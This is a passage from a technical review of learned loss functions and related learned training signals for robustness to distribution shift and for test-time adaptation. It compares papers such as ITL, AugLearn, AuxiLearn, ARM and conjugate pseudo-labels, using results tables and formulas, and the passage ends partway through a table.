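Gao copied the competitors' DomainBed scores from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and ran only ITL. Differences in software, random seeds or tuning could therefore account for leads of a tenth of a point. On PACS, one can check the baseline because Gao also trained ResNet-50 with several other losses:

| Loss | PACS accuracy with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Generalised cross-entropy | 83.0 ± 0.2 |
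| Cross-entropy | 83.9 ± 0.5 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Focal loss | 84.6 ± 0.8 |
| Label smoothing | 84.9 ± 0.6 |
| ITL | 86.4 ± 0.5 |

Cross-entropy scored 1.6 points lower here than in the copied results, so the copied baseline made ITL's gain look smaller, at 0.9 points instead of 2.5. The discrepancy is still a concern for the other datasets, because it is larger than ITL's lead over the best rival on all of them except TerraIncognita.

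This table is also the best evidence that ITL is more than a rediscovered standard loss. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Both discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing gained one point over cross-entropy, and ITL gained another 1.5 over label smoothing. Someone who wants a simple improvement could reasonably try label smoothing first, because most deep learning software already includes it.

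Gao ranked the six methods on DomainBed and used a Nemenyi test to check whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would produce. ITL's average rank was 1.00, against 2.67 for SagNet, 3.00 for CORAL and 4.17 for ERM. Gao reports that ITL was significantly better than every method except SagNet. With six methods and six datasets, however, a difference must be about 3.1 ranks to be significant at the usual 5% level. ITL's lead over ERM only narrowly meets that threshold, and its lead over CORAL falls short. The threshold would be lower if Gao ranked the methods on individual target domains rather than whole datasets, which may be the case.

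The 2022 paper's abstract calls the results state-of-the-art. The thesis a year later instead describes "excellent performance" and presents ITL as a simple baseline, which fits these numbers better.

### Accuracy within and across distributions

ITL performs better than the other loss on unseen domains but slightly worse on the source domains. Gao compared the two losses on PACS, using new images from the source domains and images from the held-out domain.

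| | Cross-entropy | ITL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Accuracy on new images from the source domains | 99.34 | 98.96 |
| Accuracy on the unseen domain | 81.5 | 84.4 |

Compared with cross-entropy, ITL raised the error rate within the training distribution from 0.66% to 1.04%, an increase of more than half, but lowered it across domains from 18.5% to 15.6%. If these figures are taken at face value, ITL makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 12% of the images come from an unseen domain.

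Gao attributes the result to stronger regularisation, meaning ITL stops the network from fitting the details of its source domains too closely. The training loss supports this, since it was zero to the reported precision with cross-entropy and slightly above zero with ITL. But both networks classified every training image correctly, so ITL did not prevent memorisation. It seems to have changed how confidently the network fitted the images.

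ITL left the network less certain about the target images it misclassified, which is desirable, but focal loss did much the same without matching ITL's accuracy, so lower confidence alone does not explain that accuracy. When Gao multiplied the trained weights by random noise, accuracy on OfficeHome fell less with ITL than with cross-entropy. This suggests that the ITL network had settled in a flatter region of weight space, which often accompanies good generalisation, but it does not show that flatness caused the gain.

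If ITL is mainly a regulariser, a loss learned on held-out digits at familiar rotations might have a similar shape. Gao did not run that control, and it is also missing for the feature critic.

### Limits of a fixed loss

Gao lists several conditions under which ITL might do worse. The shift in deployment could be much larger or smaller than the rotations used to learn the loss. The tests also mostly changed the appearance of the images, $p(x)$, rather than the relation between image and label, $p(y\mid x)$. When that relation reverses, as in one domain of Colored MNIST, ITL scores 11.3%, barely above ERM.

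Gao's earlier work on wrong labels gives a concrete reason to worry about the size of the shift. Gao used CMA-ES to learn polynomial losses of the same form, varying the dataset or the network during the search so that the result would transfer. But the best shape still changed with the proportion of wrong labels, and Gao concluded that a new noise level needed a new search. ITL has no input that describes the size or kind of shift either.

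There is also no theory that explains why a loss learned from rotated digits should help with camera traps or clip art. Gao identifies this as a gap because, without a theory, one cannot tell which small problems are good for learning a loss. At present, the only way to find out whether ITL suits a new problem is to test it on held-out domains, which makes a ready-made loss less convenient.

### Evolving a loss without training any network

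Meng and Pei (2026), in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, remove the inner training run altogether. Their loss is a small neural network that takes a vector of predicted probabilities and a label. They fit it to synthetic predictions, so the search uses no images and no classifier:

1. Draw random labels and random probability vectors, with extra weight on very confident predictions and on near-ties between two classes.
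2. Define the difficulty of each pair as $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class.
3. Compare pairs of examples and penalise the loss network whenever it does not give the harder example a clearly larger loss.
4. Keep the best two of six candidate networks, mutate them to refill the group, and repeat for 80 generations.

The size of the mutations follows a chaotic sequence, $x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$, which mixes many small changes with a few large ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, replacing cross-entropy with the finished loss raised accuracy from 87.6% to 91.1% with an 8-layer ResNet and from 92.5% to 93.9% with a 32-layer one. The best earlier learned losses in the comparison reached 90.7% and 93.9%, respectively.

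These are good results for a search that takes so little compute, but it is hard to see why the search objective would produce them. Any loss that rises whenever $p_y$ falls, including cross-entropy, orders the examples correctly, so the objective contains no information about which of these losses generalises best. In Meng and Pei's own comparison, a loss network fitted by gradient descent also ordered the synthetic examples well, yet the 32-layer classifier trained with it reached only 92.3%, slightly less than with cross-entropy. The gains must therefore come from the evolutionary search and the design of the loss network, not from the ordering rule alone.

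This approach has no training horizon and therefore no short-horizon bias, but it also has no virtual test domain. Meng and Pei tested the loss only on CIFAR-10's standard test images, which come from the same distribution as the training images, so its effect on robustness to shift is unknown. Their loss network takes exactly ten classes, so using it on OfficeHome's 65 would require another search.

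### Losses proposed by language models

A language model can write a loss as program code. In a typical system, the model proposes changes to a program, and the system runs and scores each version, then gives the best ones back to the model as examples. Because this search requires only a score, the loss can contain steps that have no useful derivative with respect to its design.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) applied such a search to an auxiliary loss for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. The discovered loss adds a penalty when experts are used too little. It is meant to spread the work evenly, not to keep features useful on an unseen domain.

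Searches without a language model also remain in use. *Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (2026) includes both cross-entropy and a loss called NGL among its options for image classifiers. NGL came from genetic programming, which builds formulas from elementary operations and recombines and mutates them.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a leave-one-domain-out test of a loss that a language model proposed. Such a test would need more care than ITL's, because a search over many programs can select one that scored well on the validation data by chance. *EvoRank* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve systems for ranking search results, recommends first measuring the noise of the evaluation, then checking with one hand-built candidate that the search can produce effects larger than that noise. A held-out audit, rather than the search's own scores, should then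 decide what counts as an improvement.

For domain generalisation, the audit would have to use a domain that was not used in the search. Standard datasets such as PACS are not ideal, because the language model was probably trained on many papers about which methods work on them. A new dataset would make the audit more reliable.

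## What other training signals can be learned?

The learned losses described so far take a network's weights, features or predictions as input. Researchers have used the same bilevel procedure to learn other parts of training, including the images, the labels, the choice of what to predict and how the optimiser updates the weights. Most of this work aims for better results from limited data, not robustness to distribution shift.

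### Learned augmentation

Data augmentation alters training images, for example by flipping or recolouring them, but keeps their labels. Earlier methods for domain generalisation trained image generators with hand-written objectives, such as making new images look unlike the sources without changing what they depict. *Learning to Augment via Implicit Differentiation for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated shift instead. Its method, AugLearn, passes the training images through a small image-to-image network, the augmenter, whose weights take the place of the loss parameters $\omega$. With sketches as the target in PACS, each round goes as follows.

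1. Split the source domains at random, for example into photographs and paintings on one side and cartoons on the other.
2. Change the photographs and paintings with the augmenter, and train the classifier on the results for a few steps with ordinary cross-entropy.
3. Measure the classifier's cross-entropy on the cartoons. This is the outer objective.
4. Use the implicit gradient to adjust the augmenter so that training on its output would lower that error.

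The implicit gradient assumes that training has converged, which a few steps do not achieve, so step 4 is only a rough approximation.

The augmenter has about 6,650 weights, compared with 11 million in the ResNet-18 classifier, and is needed only during training. A variant, AugLearn-F, splits each image into wave patterns of different frequencies, changes the patterns, and recombines them into an image.

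The table gives accuracy on PACS, averaged over five runs. MixStyle is a hand-designed method that blends the style statistics of different images inside the network.

| Method | Art paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.5 | 75.2 | 96.2 | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| AugLearn without bilevel training | 81.6 | 76.3 | 93.8 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| AugLearn | 82.9 | 78.8 | 94.5 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
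| AugLearn-F | 81.9 | 79.2 | 95.3 | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| MixStyle | 84.1 | 78.8 | 96.1 | 75.9 | 83.7 |
| MixStyle with AugLearn | 84.1 | 79.0 | 95.2 | 81.5 | 85.0 |

AugLearn gains 4.6 points over ERM, mostly on sketches, and loses 1.7 points on photographs. The loss is unsurprising because the network starts from weights trained on photographs and the augmenter changes its training images drastically. *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (Aminbeidokhti, 2024) addresses this risk by choosing between a weak, safe augmentation and a stronger, more varied one.

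In the second row, the augmenter learns from the held-out domains by ordinary gradient descent, without accounting for its effect on the classifier's training. It still gains 3.2 points, so the bilevel part contributes only 1.4. Wang and colleagues do not test an augmenter with fixed random weights, which would show how much of the 3.2 points requires learning. They argue that simulated shift works much better than the hand-written objectives of earlier augmenters, but their table appears to swap the sketch and average columns for two of those methods. With the columns restored, the better of the two, DDAIG, averages 83.1%, only a point behind AugLearn.

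On OfficeHome, AugLearn raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 65.6%, and about nine tenths of that gain came from clip art. AugLearn-F reached 65.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that changing frequencies is more effective than changing pixels, but the evidence is weak because AugLearn-F leads AugLearn by 0.2 points on PACS and trails it by 0.3 on OfficeHome. Their third dataset, Digits-DG, has four domains, which are collections of digits with different fonts, strokes and backgrounds. They describe their results on it as state-of-the-art and give the figures in supplementary material.

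### Labels invented by a second network

An auxiliary task gives a network something to predict besides its main task, in the hope of improving the features the tasks share. Normally a person has to design the task and label the data. In *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning*, Liu, Davison and Johns (2019) train a second network to generate the labels. Their method, MAXL, gives this label network an image and its true class, and the network divides the class into subclasses, as a person might divide dogs into breeds. The main network learns to predict both the class and the subclass.

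To train its label network, MAXL first has the main network take a trial gradient step on the sum of the main and auxiliary losses. The outer objective, which the label network is trained to minimize, is the main network's loss on the true classes after this step. Labels are therefore good if learning to predict them also improves the main task. MAXL measures this improvement on training data rather than held-out images, so its outer objective contains no simulated shift.

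The label network can fall into a trivial solution in which it gives every image of a class the same subclass. Predicting the subclass then teaches the main network nothing new. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a term to the outer objective:

$$\lambda\sum_k\bar y_k\ln\bar y_k$$

Here $\bar y_k$ is the average probability of subclass $k$ over a batch, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If every image in the batch is a dog and all of them go into the first of two subclasses, the sum is 0. If they divide evenly between the two, it falls to $2\times0.5\ln0.5=-0.69$, so minimising the objective favours using both. The probabilities are averaged before the sum is computed, so the label network can still assign each image confidently. The term only rewards variety, so random labels would satisfy it too.

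MAXL's gains on ordinary test images were small. With the best number of subclasses, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.2% to 55.4% on UCF-101, a collection of human actions. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes people have grouped into broader categories, training with MAXL's subclasses worked about as well as training with the human-made ones. Some of MAXL's subclasses made sense, such as nines with tails pointing in different directions, but most had no obvious theme, and they changed when Liu and colleagues retrained the network. They did not test MAXL on shifted data.

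In *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020) also train a label network, but they evaluate it by the main loss on a separate set of images and update it using the implicit gradient. They compared their method, AuxiLearn, with MAXL and a version of MAXL whose label network keeps its random initial weights. The table gives accuracy after training on 5% of CIFAR-10 and on about 30 images per class for birds and pets.

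| Training | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 50.8 | 37.2 | 26.1 |
| MAXL, random label network | 56.1 | 39.6 | 26.2 |
| MAXL | 58.2 | 40.7 | 26.3 |
| AuxiLearn | 60.7 | 44.5 | 37.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the random label network accounts for 5.3 of MAXL's 7.4-point gain. Predicting almost any consistent function of the image seems to help when labels are scarce, so AugLearn's lack of a random control is more of a concern. AuxiLearn's advantage is much larger on pets, where MAXL barely improved on training with the main task alone.

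Navon and colleagues found that holding out labelled images for the outer objective consistently helped, whereas Liu and colleagues had tried unseen validation images for MAXL and found them less useful than the training data. The two methods also compute their gradients differently, so these results don't establish which outer objective is better, but they do suggest that holding out data does not automatically improve a learned signal.

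### Learned combinations of losses

AuxiLearn has a second use, for cases where several auxiliary losses already exist and the difficulty is choosing their weights. For each image, a small network $g_\omega$ takes the main loss $\ell_0$ and the auxiliary losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$ and returns one number, which training adds to the main loss:

$$\ell_0+g_\omega(\ell_0,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K)$$

The gradient of $\ell_j$ then has the weight $\partial g_\omega/\partial\ell_j$, which can vary from image to image, unlike the fixed weight $\lambda$ on CORAL. Navon and colleagues constrain $g_\omega$ to be non-decreasing in each input because this made training more stable. As before, the outer objective is the main loss on held-out images from the same dataset.

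The main test uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each image is also labelled for 312 visible attributes, such as bill shape, and each attribute provides an auxiliary loss. With species labels on five images per class, accuracy was 35.5% for the main task alone, 41.5% with equal weights and 42.6% with the best earlier weighting method. A learned weighted sum of the losses reached 41.7%, and a nonlinear network that combined them reached 47.1%. But a deep network with no nonlinearities, which can represent only weighted sums, reached 45.8%, so most of the improvement over the simple learned sum seems to come from easier optimisation rather than a more expressive loss.

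Navon and colleagues also derive a condition under which an auxiliary loss helps. Suppose training on the main task has converged. Let $v$ be the gradient of the held-out loss, $u$ the gradient of the auxiliary loss and $A$ the Hessian of the training loss. If training then includes the auxiliary loss with a small weight $w$, the held-out loss $\mathcal{L}_A$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_A}{dw}=-\,v\cdot A^{-1}u$$

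One-step methods such as Feature-Critic use the plain dot product $v\cdot u$, which can differ in sign from the product that includes the inverse Hessian. For example, with two weights of curvature 1 and 0.01, $u=(1,1)$ and $v=(1,-0.1)$, the dot product is 0.9, so the auxiliary loss appears to help. With the inverse Hessian, the product is $1-10=-9$, so training to convergence with the auxiliary loss would raise the held-out loss. This is short-horizon bias again, since the low-curvature weight matters only over many steps.

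Navon and colleagues show that a learned loss with few parameters can still meta-overfit. They construct a classifier with one weight $W$ that can fit any labelling of suitably chosen points, and add the learned loss $(\omega-W)^2$. Choosing the loss's only parameter, $\omega$, amounts to choosing $W$, so the outer problem can memorise the held-out labels. The example is artificial, but it shows that having few parameters, such as ITL's 12, does not by itself rule out meta-overfitting.

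### Searched losses in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's encoder turns camera images or sensor readings into features. An auxiliary loss often trains the encoder to predict part of the agent's experience. Researchers have proposed many versions, such as predicting the next state or the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (He et al., 2022) searches over these choices.

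Each candidate loss uses one subset of the elements in a sequence to predict another. A sequence has up to 11 time steps, each with a state, an action and a reward. The longest sequence therefore has 33 elements, and each can be in or out of either subset, which gives $2^{66}$ combinations. Multiplying by ten ways of measuring the prediction error and adding the shorter sequences gives about $7.5\times10^{20}$ losses. Mean squared error did best in early tests, so He and colleagues used it throughout and searched only over the subsets.

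The search is evolutionary. It trains an agent with each of 100 candidates, scores them by the area under the learning curve, and produces the next generation by mutating and combining the best quarter. The area rewards fast learning as well as a good final result. He and colleagues ran this on three simulated control tasks with camera images, with a budget of 16,000 GPU hours for each. They then retrained agents with five leading candidates on all three tasks and chose the best loss:

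$$\Big\lVert\,h\big(g(s_{t+1}),a_{t+1},a_{t+2},a_{t+3}\big)-\big[r_t,\;r_{t+1},\;\hat g(s_{t+2}),\;\hat g(s_{t+3})\big]\Big\rVert_2$$

Here $s$, $a$ and $r$ are the states, actions and rewards, $g$ is the encoder, $\hat g$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and $h$ is a small prediction network. The loss mostly trains the encoder to predict the next two states from the current state and the agent's actions. It also includes a reward from the previous time step and an action taken after the last predicted state, which a human designer would probably have left out.

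The table compares it with CURL, a hand-designed loss that trains the encoder to match two random crops of the same image. The search used none of these tasks. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Task | CURL, 100,000 steps | Searched loss, 100,000 steps | CURL, 500,000 steps | Searched loss, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-Spin | 767 | 872 | 926 | 983 |
| Cartpole-Swingup | 582 | 815 | 841 | 864 |
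| Ball in cup | 769 | 862 | 959 | 970 |

The searched loss mainly speeds up learning, since the gaps are much smaller after 500,000 steps. The CURL scores come from its original paper, so differences in set-up may also contribute to the gaps. With sensor readings instead of images, the searched loss beat all the baselines in 12 of 18 tasks. A new search on sensor readings took another 5,000 GPU hours and produced a loss that beat them all in 16. The searched loss also beat the baselines on 26 Atari games, which have different controls and a different learning algorithm.

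The best loss depends on the type of input, though. On a simulated cheetah-running task, candidate losses based on reconstructing the current state's features scored an average of 42 points higher than the others when the inputs were images, but 50 points lower when they were sensor readings. He et al. suggest that reconstruction helps with images because random cropping makes the reconstruction task less trivial.

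These experiments test whether the learned loss works in new environments. Each agent trains from scratch in the environment where it is scored, so the agent itself faces no distribution shift. Gao's experiments with ITL tested how well both the loss and the trained model transfer.

### Learned loss geometry

The optimiser's steps can also be learned while the loss stays fixed. Zhang, Li and Giannakis (2025), in *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning*, do this for few-shot tasks, in which a network must learn new classes from one or five labelled images each. Ordinary gradient descent treats a change of a given size in a weight as equally large wherever the weight starts. Their method, MetaMiDA, learns a different measure of distance. It stores the weights in transformed form, as $z$, and uses a learned function $h^*$ to recover the actual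 weights $\theta$:

$$\theta=\nabla h^*(z),\qquad z\leftarrow z-\alpha\nabla L(\theta)$$

If $h^*(z)=\tfrac12z^2$, then $\theta=z$ and the update is gradient descent. If $h^*$ is the softplus function, then $\theta=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the same gradient changes $\theta$ by different amounts depending on $z$. Raising $z$ by 0.4 increases $\theta$ by 0.099 when $z$ starts at 0, but by only 0.015 when it starts at 3. MetaMiDA learns both the starting point and $h^*$, which is a neural network constrained to be convex and smooth so that the updates remain well defined. The outer objective is the loss on new images from each training task after five such updates, averaged over the tasks.

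Zhang and colleagues trained on miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested on tasks with five bird classes from CUB or five car models. The table gives accuracy with five labelled images per class. Approximate GAP and GAP also learn how to rescale the gradient, but use different formulas.

| Method | miniImageNet | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 63.1 | 53.1 | 44.6 |
| Approximate GAP | 70.8 | 62.9 | 53.3 |
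| GAP | 71.6 | 64.9 | 55.0 |
| MetaMiDA | 72.1 | 64.7 | 54.2 |

MetaMiDA leads MAML by 9.0 points on miniImageNet, 11.6 on birds and 9.6 on cars, so its advantage holds when the dataset changes. Approximate GAP comes within two points of MetaMiDA on all three datasets, and GAP is slightly ahead on both shifted ones, so most of that advantage is not specific to the learned distance. GAP takes 42% more time than MAML, while MetaMiDA takes 14% more. Zhang and colleagues argue that the learned geometry transfers because it depends partly on the network's structure, which stays the same when the images change.

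### Evidence of robustness to shift

AugLearn is the only one of these methods with direct evidence for domain generalisation, because its classifiers were tested on domains that supplied no training data. MetaMiDA's results on birds and cars show that a learned way of adapting can transfer across datasets, but the network receives labelled examples from the new dataset before the test. The experiments with MAXL, AuxiLearn and the searched reinforcement learning loss do not test a trained network on a shifted distribution. AuxiLearn would be easy to test this way, because its held-out images could come from a different source domain. The bird attributes would suit such a test, since the shape of a bill is the same in a photograph and a drawing.

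## Can a learned loss adapt a network to new data after training?

Test-time adaptation keeps updating a network's weights after training, whereas domain generalisation fixes them before any target data arrive. Given a batch of unlabelled target images, such as 50 sketches, the network takes one or a few gradient steps on a loss that needs no labels, then predicts the images' classes. Unlike in domain adaptation, developers need not know the target in advance, because training still uses only the source domains. But the network also learns from target inputs, which domain generalisation does not allow and ERM does not use, so a higher score than ERM's does not show that it learned better features from the sources.

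The usual label-free loss is the entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With two classes, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50, while 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.20. Minimising entropy therefore makes the network more confident in the class that already has the highest probability, which helps only if that class is usually correct.

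Tent, a 2021 method by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, uses this loss to train a small part of the network. Batch normalisation layers subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and shift. Tent trains only the scales and shifts, and takes the means and standard deviations from the target batch instead of the training data. Replacing these statistics needs no gradient, and doing only that is a separate method called batch-norm adaptation.

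### How adaptation fails

A network that labels every image "dog" with full confidence has zero entropy, so its loss is as low as that of a perfect, fully confident classifier. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the predictions. The network can scale up its logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. Multiplying logits of 1 and 0 by ten cuts the entropy from 0.58 to 0.0005 and leaves the predicted class unchanged. The network can also collapse, moving all its outputs towards one dominant class. Both shortcuts are more likely when the original network is weak, because its entropy gradients are less reliable.

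*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the shift itself, which can merge the feature clusters of different classes before adaptation starts. Minimising entropy then reinforces the wrong grouping. Low entropy also does not reliably indicate successful adaptation. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), two runs that processed blurred images one at a time differed only in their random seed. One ended with an entropy of 0.247 and classified 45.1% of the images correctly, while the other ended with 0.241 and classified 34.6% correctly.

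The mix of classes in a batch matters too. Suppose a feature measuring leg length equals 5 for horses and 1 for houses. In an even mixture the mean is 3, so subtracting it gives $+2$ for horses and $-2$ for houses. In a batch of only horses the mean is 5, so every horse gets 0, which is halfway between the two classes. Very small batches, batches sorted by class, and label shift all cause this error. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the class frequencies $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same.

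Most remedies keep the entropy loss and add safeguards. EATA skips images with high entropy and penalises changes to weights that mattered on the source data. SAR, which *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes as a response to small batches and label imbalance, also skips uncertain images. It then minimises the highest entropy within a small distance $r$ of the current weights:

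$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le r}\ H(\theta+\Delta)$$

SAR favours flat regions of the loss, where one bad batch does less damage. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties on the features. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026), on adapting smart glasses, replaces the entropy loss with cross-entropy on labelled images. A host computer corrupts stored images to imitate the new conditions and trains the network on them. Because the images have labels, the loss penalises the network for giving every image the same prediction. This method works only if someone can imitate the shift.

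### The learned loss in Adaptive Risk Minimization

Tent adapts a network that was not trained to adapt. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (ARM), Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2021) train the network for the adaptation step it will later take. Their example is a looped character that one person writes as a "2" and another as an "a". A fixed classifier must get one of them wrong, but an adaptive one can use other characters by the same writer to tell which is meant.

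In the learned-loss variant of ARM, a small network with parameters $\omega$, the scorer, supplies the label-free loss. Training repeats the following episode:

1. Pick a training domain, such as one writer, and draw $K$ images from it.
2. Compute the logits for each image with the current weights $\theta$. The scorer turns each image's logits into one number, $v_k$.
3. Take a trial step that shrinks these numbers, without using any labels:

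$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\lVert v\rVert_2,\qquad v=(v_1,\dots,v_K)$$

4. Measure the cross-entropy of the adapted weights $\theta'$ on the same images, this time with their labels.
5. Update both $\theta$ and $\omega$ to reduce that cross-entropy, differentiating through the trial step.

After deployment, the network repeats steps 2 and 3 on a batch of target images and predicts with $\theta'$. The scorer has learned from labels in the training domains which changes in the outputs help, and the starting weights have been trained to adapt well when updated with its gradient.

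The episode uses the same images for the trial step and the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is safe because the trial step never uses the labels, so the network cannot memorise them there. ARM measures the error on the domain it has just adapted to, whereas Feature-Critic measures it on a held-out domain.

ARM has two variants without a learned loss. One adds a context network, which summarises each image in the batch, averages the summaries and passes the average to the classifier as an extra input. The other uses batch-norm adaptation but also trains on batches from one domain at a time, so that the batch statistics in training are similar to those at test time.

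Zhang and colleagues tested these on rotated digits, on handwriting from 35 new writers, and on small photographs with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Each cell below gives worst-domain accuracy, then average accuracy across domains. "Mixed batches" is a control that trains the learned loss on batches drawn from all domains at once.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Handwriting | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
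|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.5 / 93.6 | 62.4 / 79.1 | 54.1 / 70.4 | 20.3 / 41.9 |
| Batch-norm adaptation only | 78.0 / 94.4 | 65.7 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.9 | 26.5 / 42.8 |
| ARM, batch norm | 83.3 / 95.6 | 64.5 / 83.2 | 61.7 / 72.4 | 28.3 / 43.3 |
| ARM, context network | 88.0 / 96.3 | 70.9 / 86.4 | 61.2 / 70.3 | 29.1 / 43.3 |
| ARM, learned loss | 88.9 / 96.9 | 67.0 / 84.3 | 61.2 / 72.5 | 25.4 / 35.7 |
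| Learned loss, mixed batches | 79.9 / 95.0 | 64.1 / 80.8 | 60.9 / 71.3 | 21.6 / 32.6 |

The learned loss does best on Rotated MNIST, where it raises accuracy on the worst rotation by 14.4 points over ERM. That test uses the same 14 rotations as the training data, so it mostly measures how well the network specialises in rotations that were rare in training. On the new writers, who do not appear in the training data, the learned loss beats ERM by 5.2 points on average but trails the context network by 2.1.

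On Tiny ImageNet-C, the learned loss improves accuracy on the worst corruption but lowers average accuracy by 6.2 points. Zhang and colleagues describe ARM's gains as consistent, which is not true of this variant. The comparison with the context network is also uneven here, because they added batch-norm adaptation to the context network for both sets of corrupted images and don't mention adding it to the learned loss.

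The feature-critic experiments lack a control like the mixed-batch one. Compared with mixed batches, single-domain batches add nine points on the worst rotation and three on the worst writer, but almost nothing on CIFAR-10-C. Training on separate domains clearly matters for rotations, but for corrupted photographs most of the benefit seems to come from adaptation itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested only batch-norm methods on WILDS, so it is unclear how the learned loss would do there. On WILDS's animal photographs, batch-norm adaptation cut accuracy from 71.6% to 46.4%, and training on single-domain batches restored it to 70.3%. Label shift is a likely cause of the drop, because different cameras record different mixes of species. On tumour images from different hospitals, batch-norm adaptation raised accuracy from 70.3% to 88.6%.

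A more basic limit on all of these methods is that the unlabelled inputs must indicate how they should be labelled. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Blanchard and colleagues that the best adaptive model is optimal on almost every domain if $p(x)$ determines $p(y\mid x)$. For example, an expert who sees enough unlabelled pages by one writer can probably work out what a looped character means. If two domains contained identical images with different labels, no amount of unlabelled data would show which labels were correct.

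### What does a learned test-time loss look like?

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) learned a loss mainly to find out what a good one looks like. They started with a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. The loss was a small transformer that took the ResNet's logits for one image and returned a number. After each step of adapting the ResNet to unlabelled corrupted images, they measured its cross-entropy on other corrupted images with labels, and updated the loss to reduce that cross-entropy. They trained the loss on four kinds of corruption and tested it on another 15. The procedure needs labels for shifted data, which a real user would not have, and they do not propose it for practical use.

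With the learned loss, the error on the 15 test corruptions was 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for Tent. They then plotted the loss while varying one logit and holding the others fixed. The curve closely matched a rescaled entropy:

$$a\,H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(h/T)\big)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the vector of logits, $a$ sets the size of the loss, and $T$ is a temperature that makes the probabilities less extreme when it is above 1. Adapting with the fitted formula gave an error of 12.32%, no higher than with the neural network.

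The result held across changes to the network's size, the corruption, its severity and the loss in the outer problem. The learned loss changed shape only when the classifier's training loss changed. For a classifier trained with squared error, the learned loss resembled a negative quadratic, and adapting with it gave an error of 13.48%, compared with 14.57% for entropy.

The learned loss does not always match entropy so closely. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers and adapted to USPS handwritten digits, the error was 22.57% with ordinary entropy, 20.13% with the learned loss and 22.22% with the fitted formula. The formula achieved only about a seventh of the learned loss's improvement over ordinary entropy. A curve fitted to the loss along one logit can miss how the loss combines several logits.

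#### The convex-conjugate explanation

Many training losses have the form

$$L(h,y)=f(h)-y\cdot h$$

where $y$ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For cross-entropy, $f(h)=\ln\sum_c e^{h_c}$. For squared error, $f(h)=\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$, apart from a constant. Goyal and colleagues' argument has three steps.

1. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so its logits nearly minimise $L$ for each one. The smallest possible loss is $-f^*(y)$, where $f^*(y)=\max_h\,(y\cdot h-f(h))$ is the convex conjugate of $f$.
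2. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla f(h)=y$. The logits of a well-fitted example therefore reveal its label.
3. For an unlabelled example, one can put $\nabla f(h)$ in place of $y$. This gives a loss that needs no label:

$$L_{\mathrm{conj}}(h)=f(h)-\nabla f(h)\cdot h$$

With cross-entropy, $\nabla f(h)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $L_{\mathrm{conj}}$ equals their entropy. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. Then $f(h)=2.127$ and $\nabla f(h)\cdot h=1.762$, so the conjugate loss is 0.365. The true cross-entropy would be 0.127 if the first class were correct and 2.127 if the second were. The average of these two values, weighted by the predicted probabilities, is also 0.365. Entropy is thus the expected training loss if the predicted probabilities are right.

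For squared error, $\nabla f(h)=h$ and the conjugate loss is $-\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$, the negative quadratic that meta-learning had found. Unlike entropy, this loss has no minimum, because larger outputs always lower it. Only short training with small steps keeps the outputs from growing too large.

This is a rare case in which researchers understood a learned loss well enough to write it down without meta-learning. Their explanation is weakest under severe shift, where adaptation matters most, because step 2 requires logits close to the best ones for the image, and a severe shift may move them far away. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown which test-time loss is optimal.

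#### Results on corrupted images

The conjugate formula also gives adaptation losses for classifiers trained with less common loss functions. PolyLoss, for example, adds a multiple of $1-p_y$ to the cross-entropy, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Its conjugate loss is not the entropy. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Classifier's training loss | Test images | No adaptation | Entropy | Entropy, tuned $T$ | Conjugate |
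|---|---|---|---|---|---|
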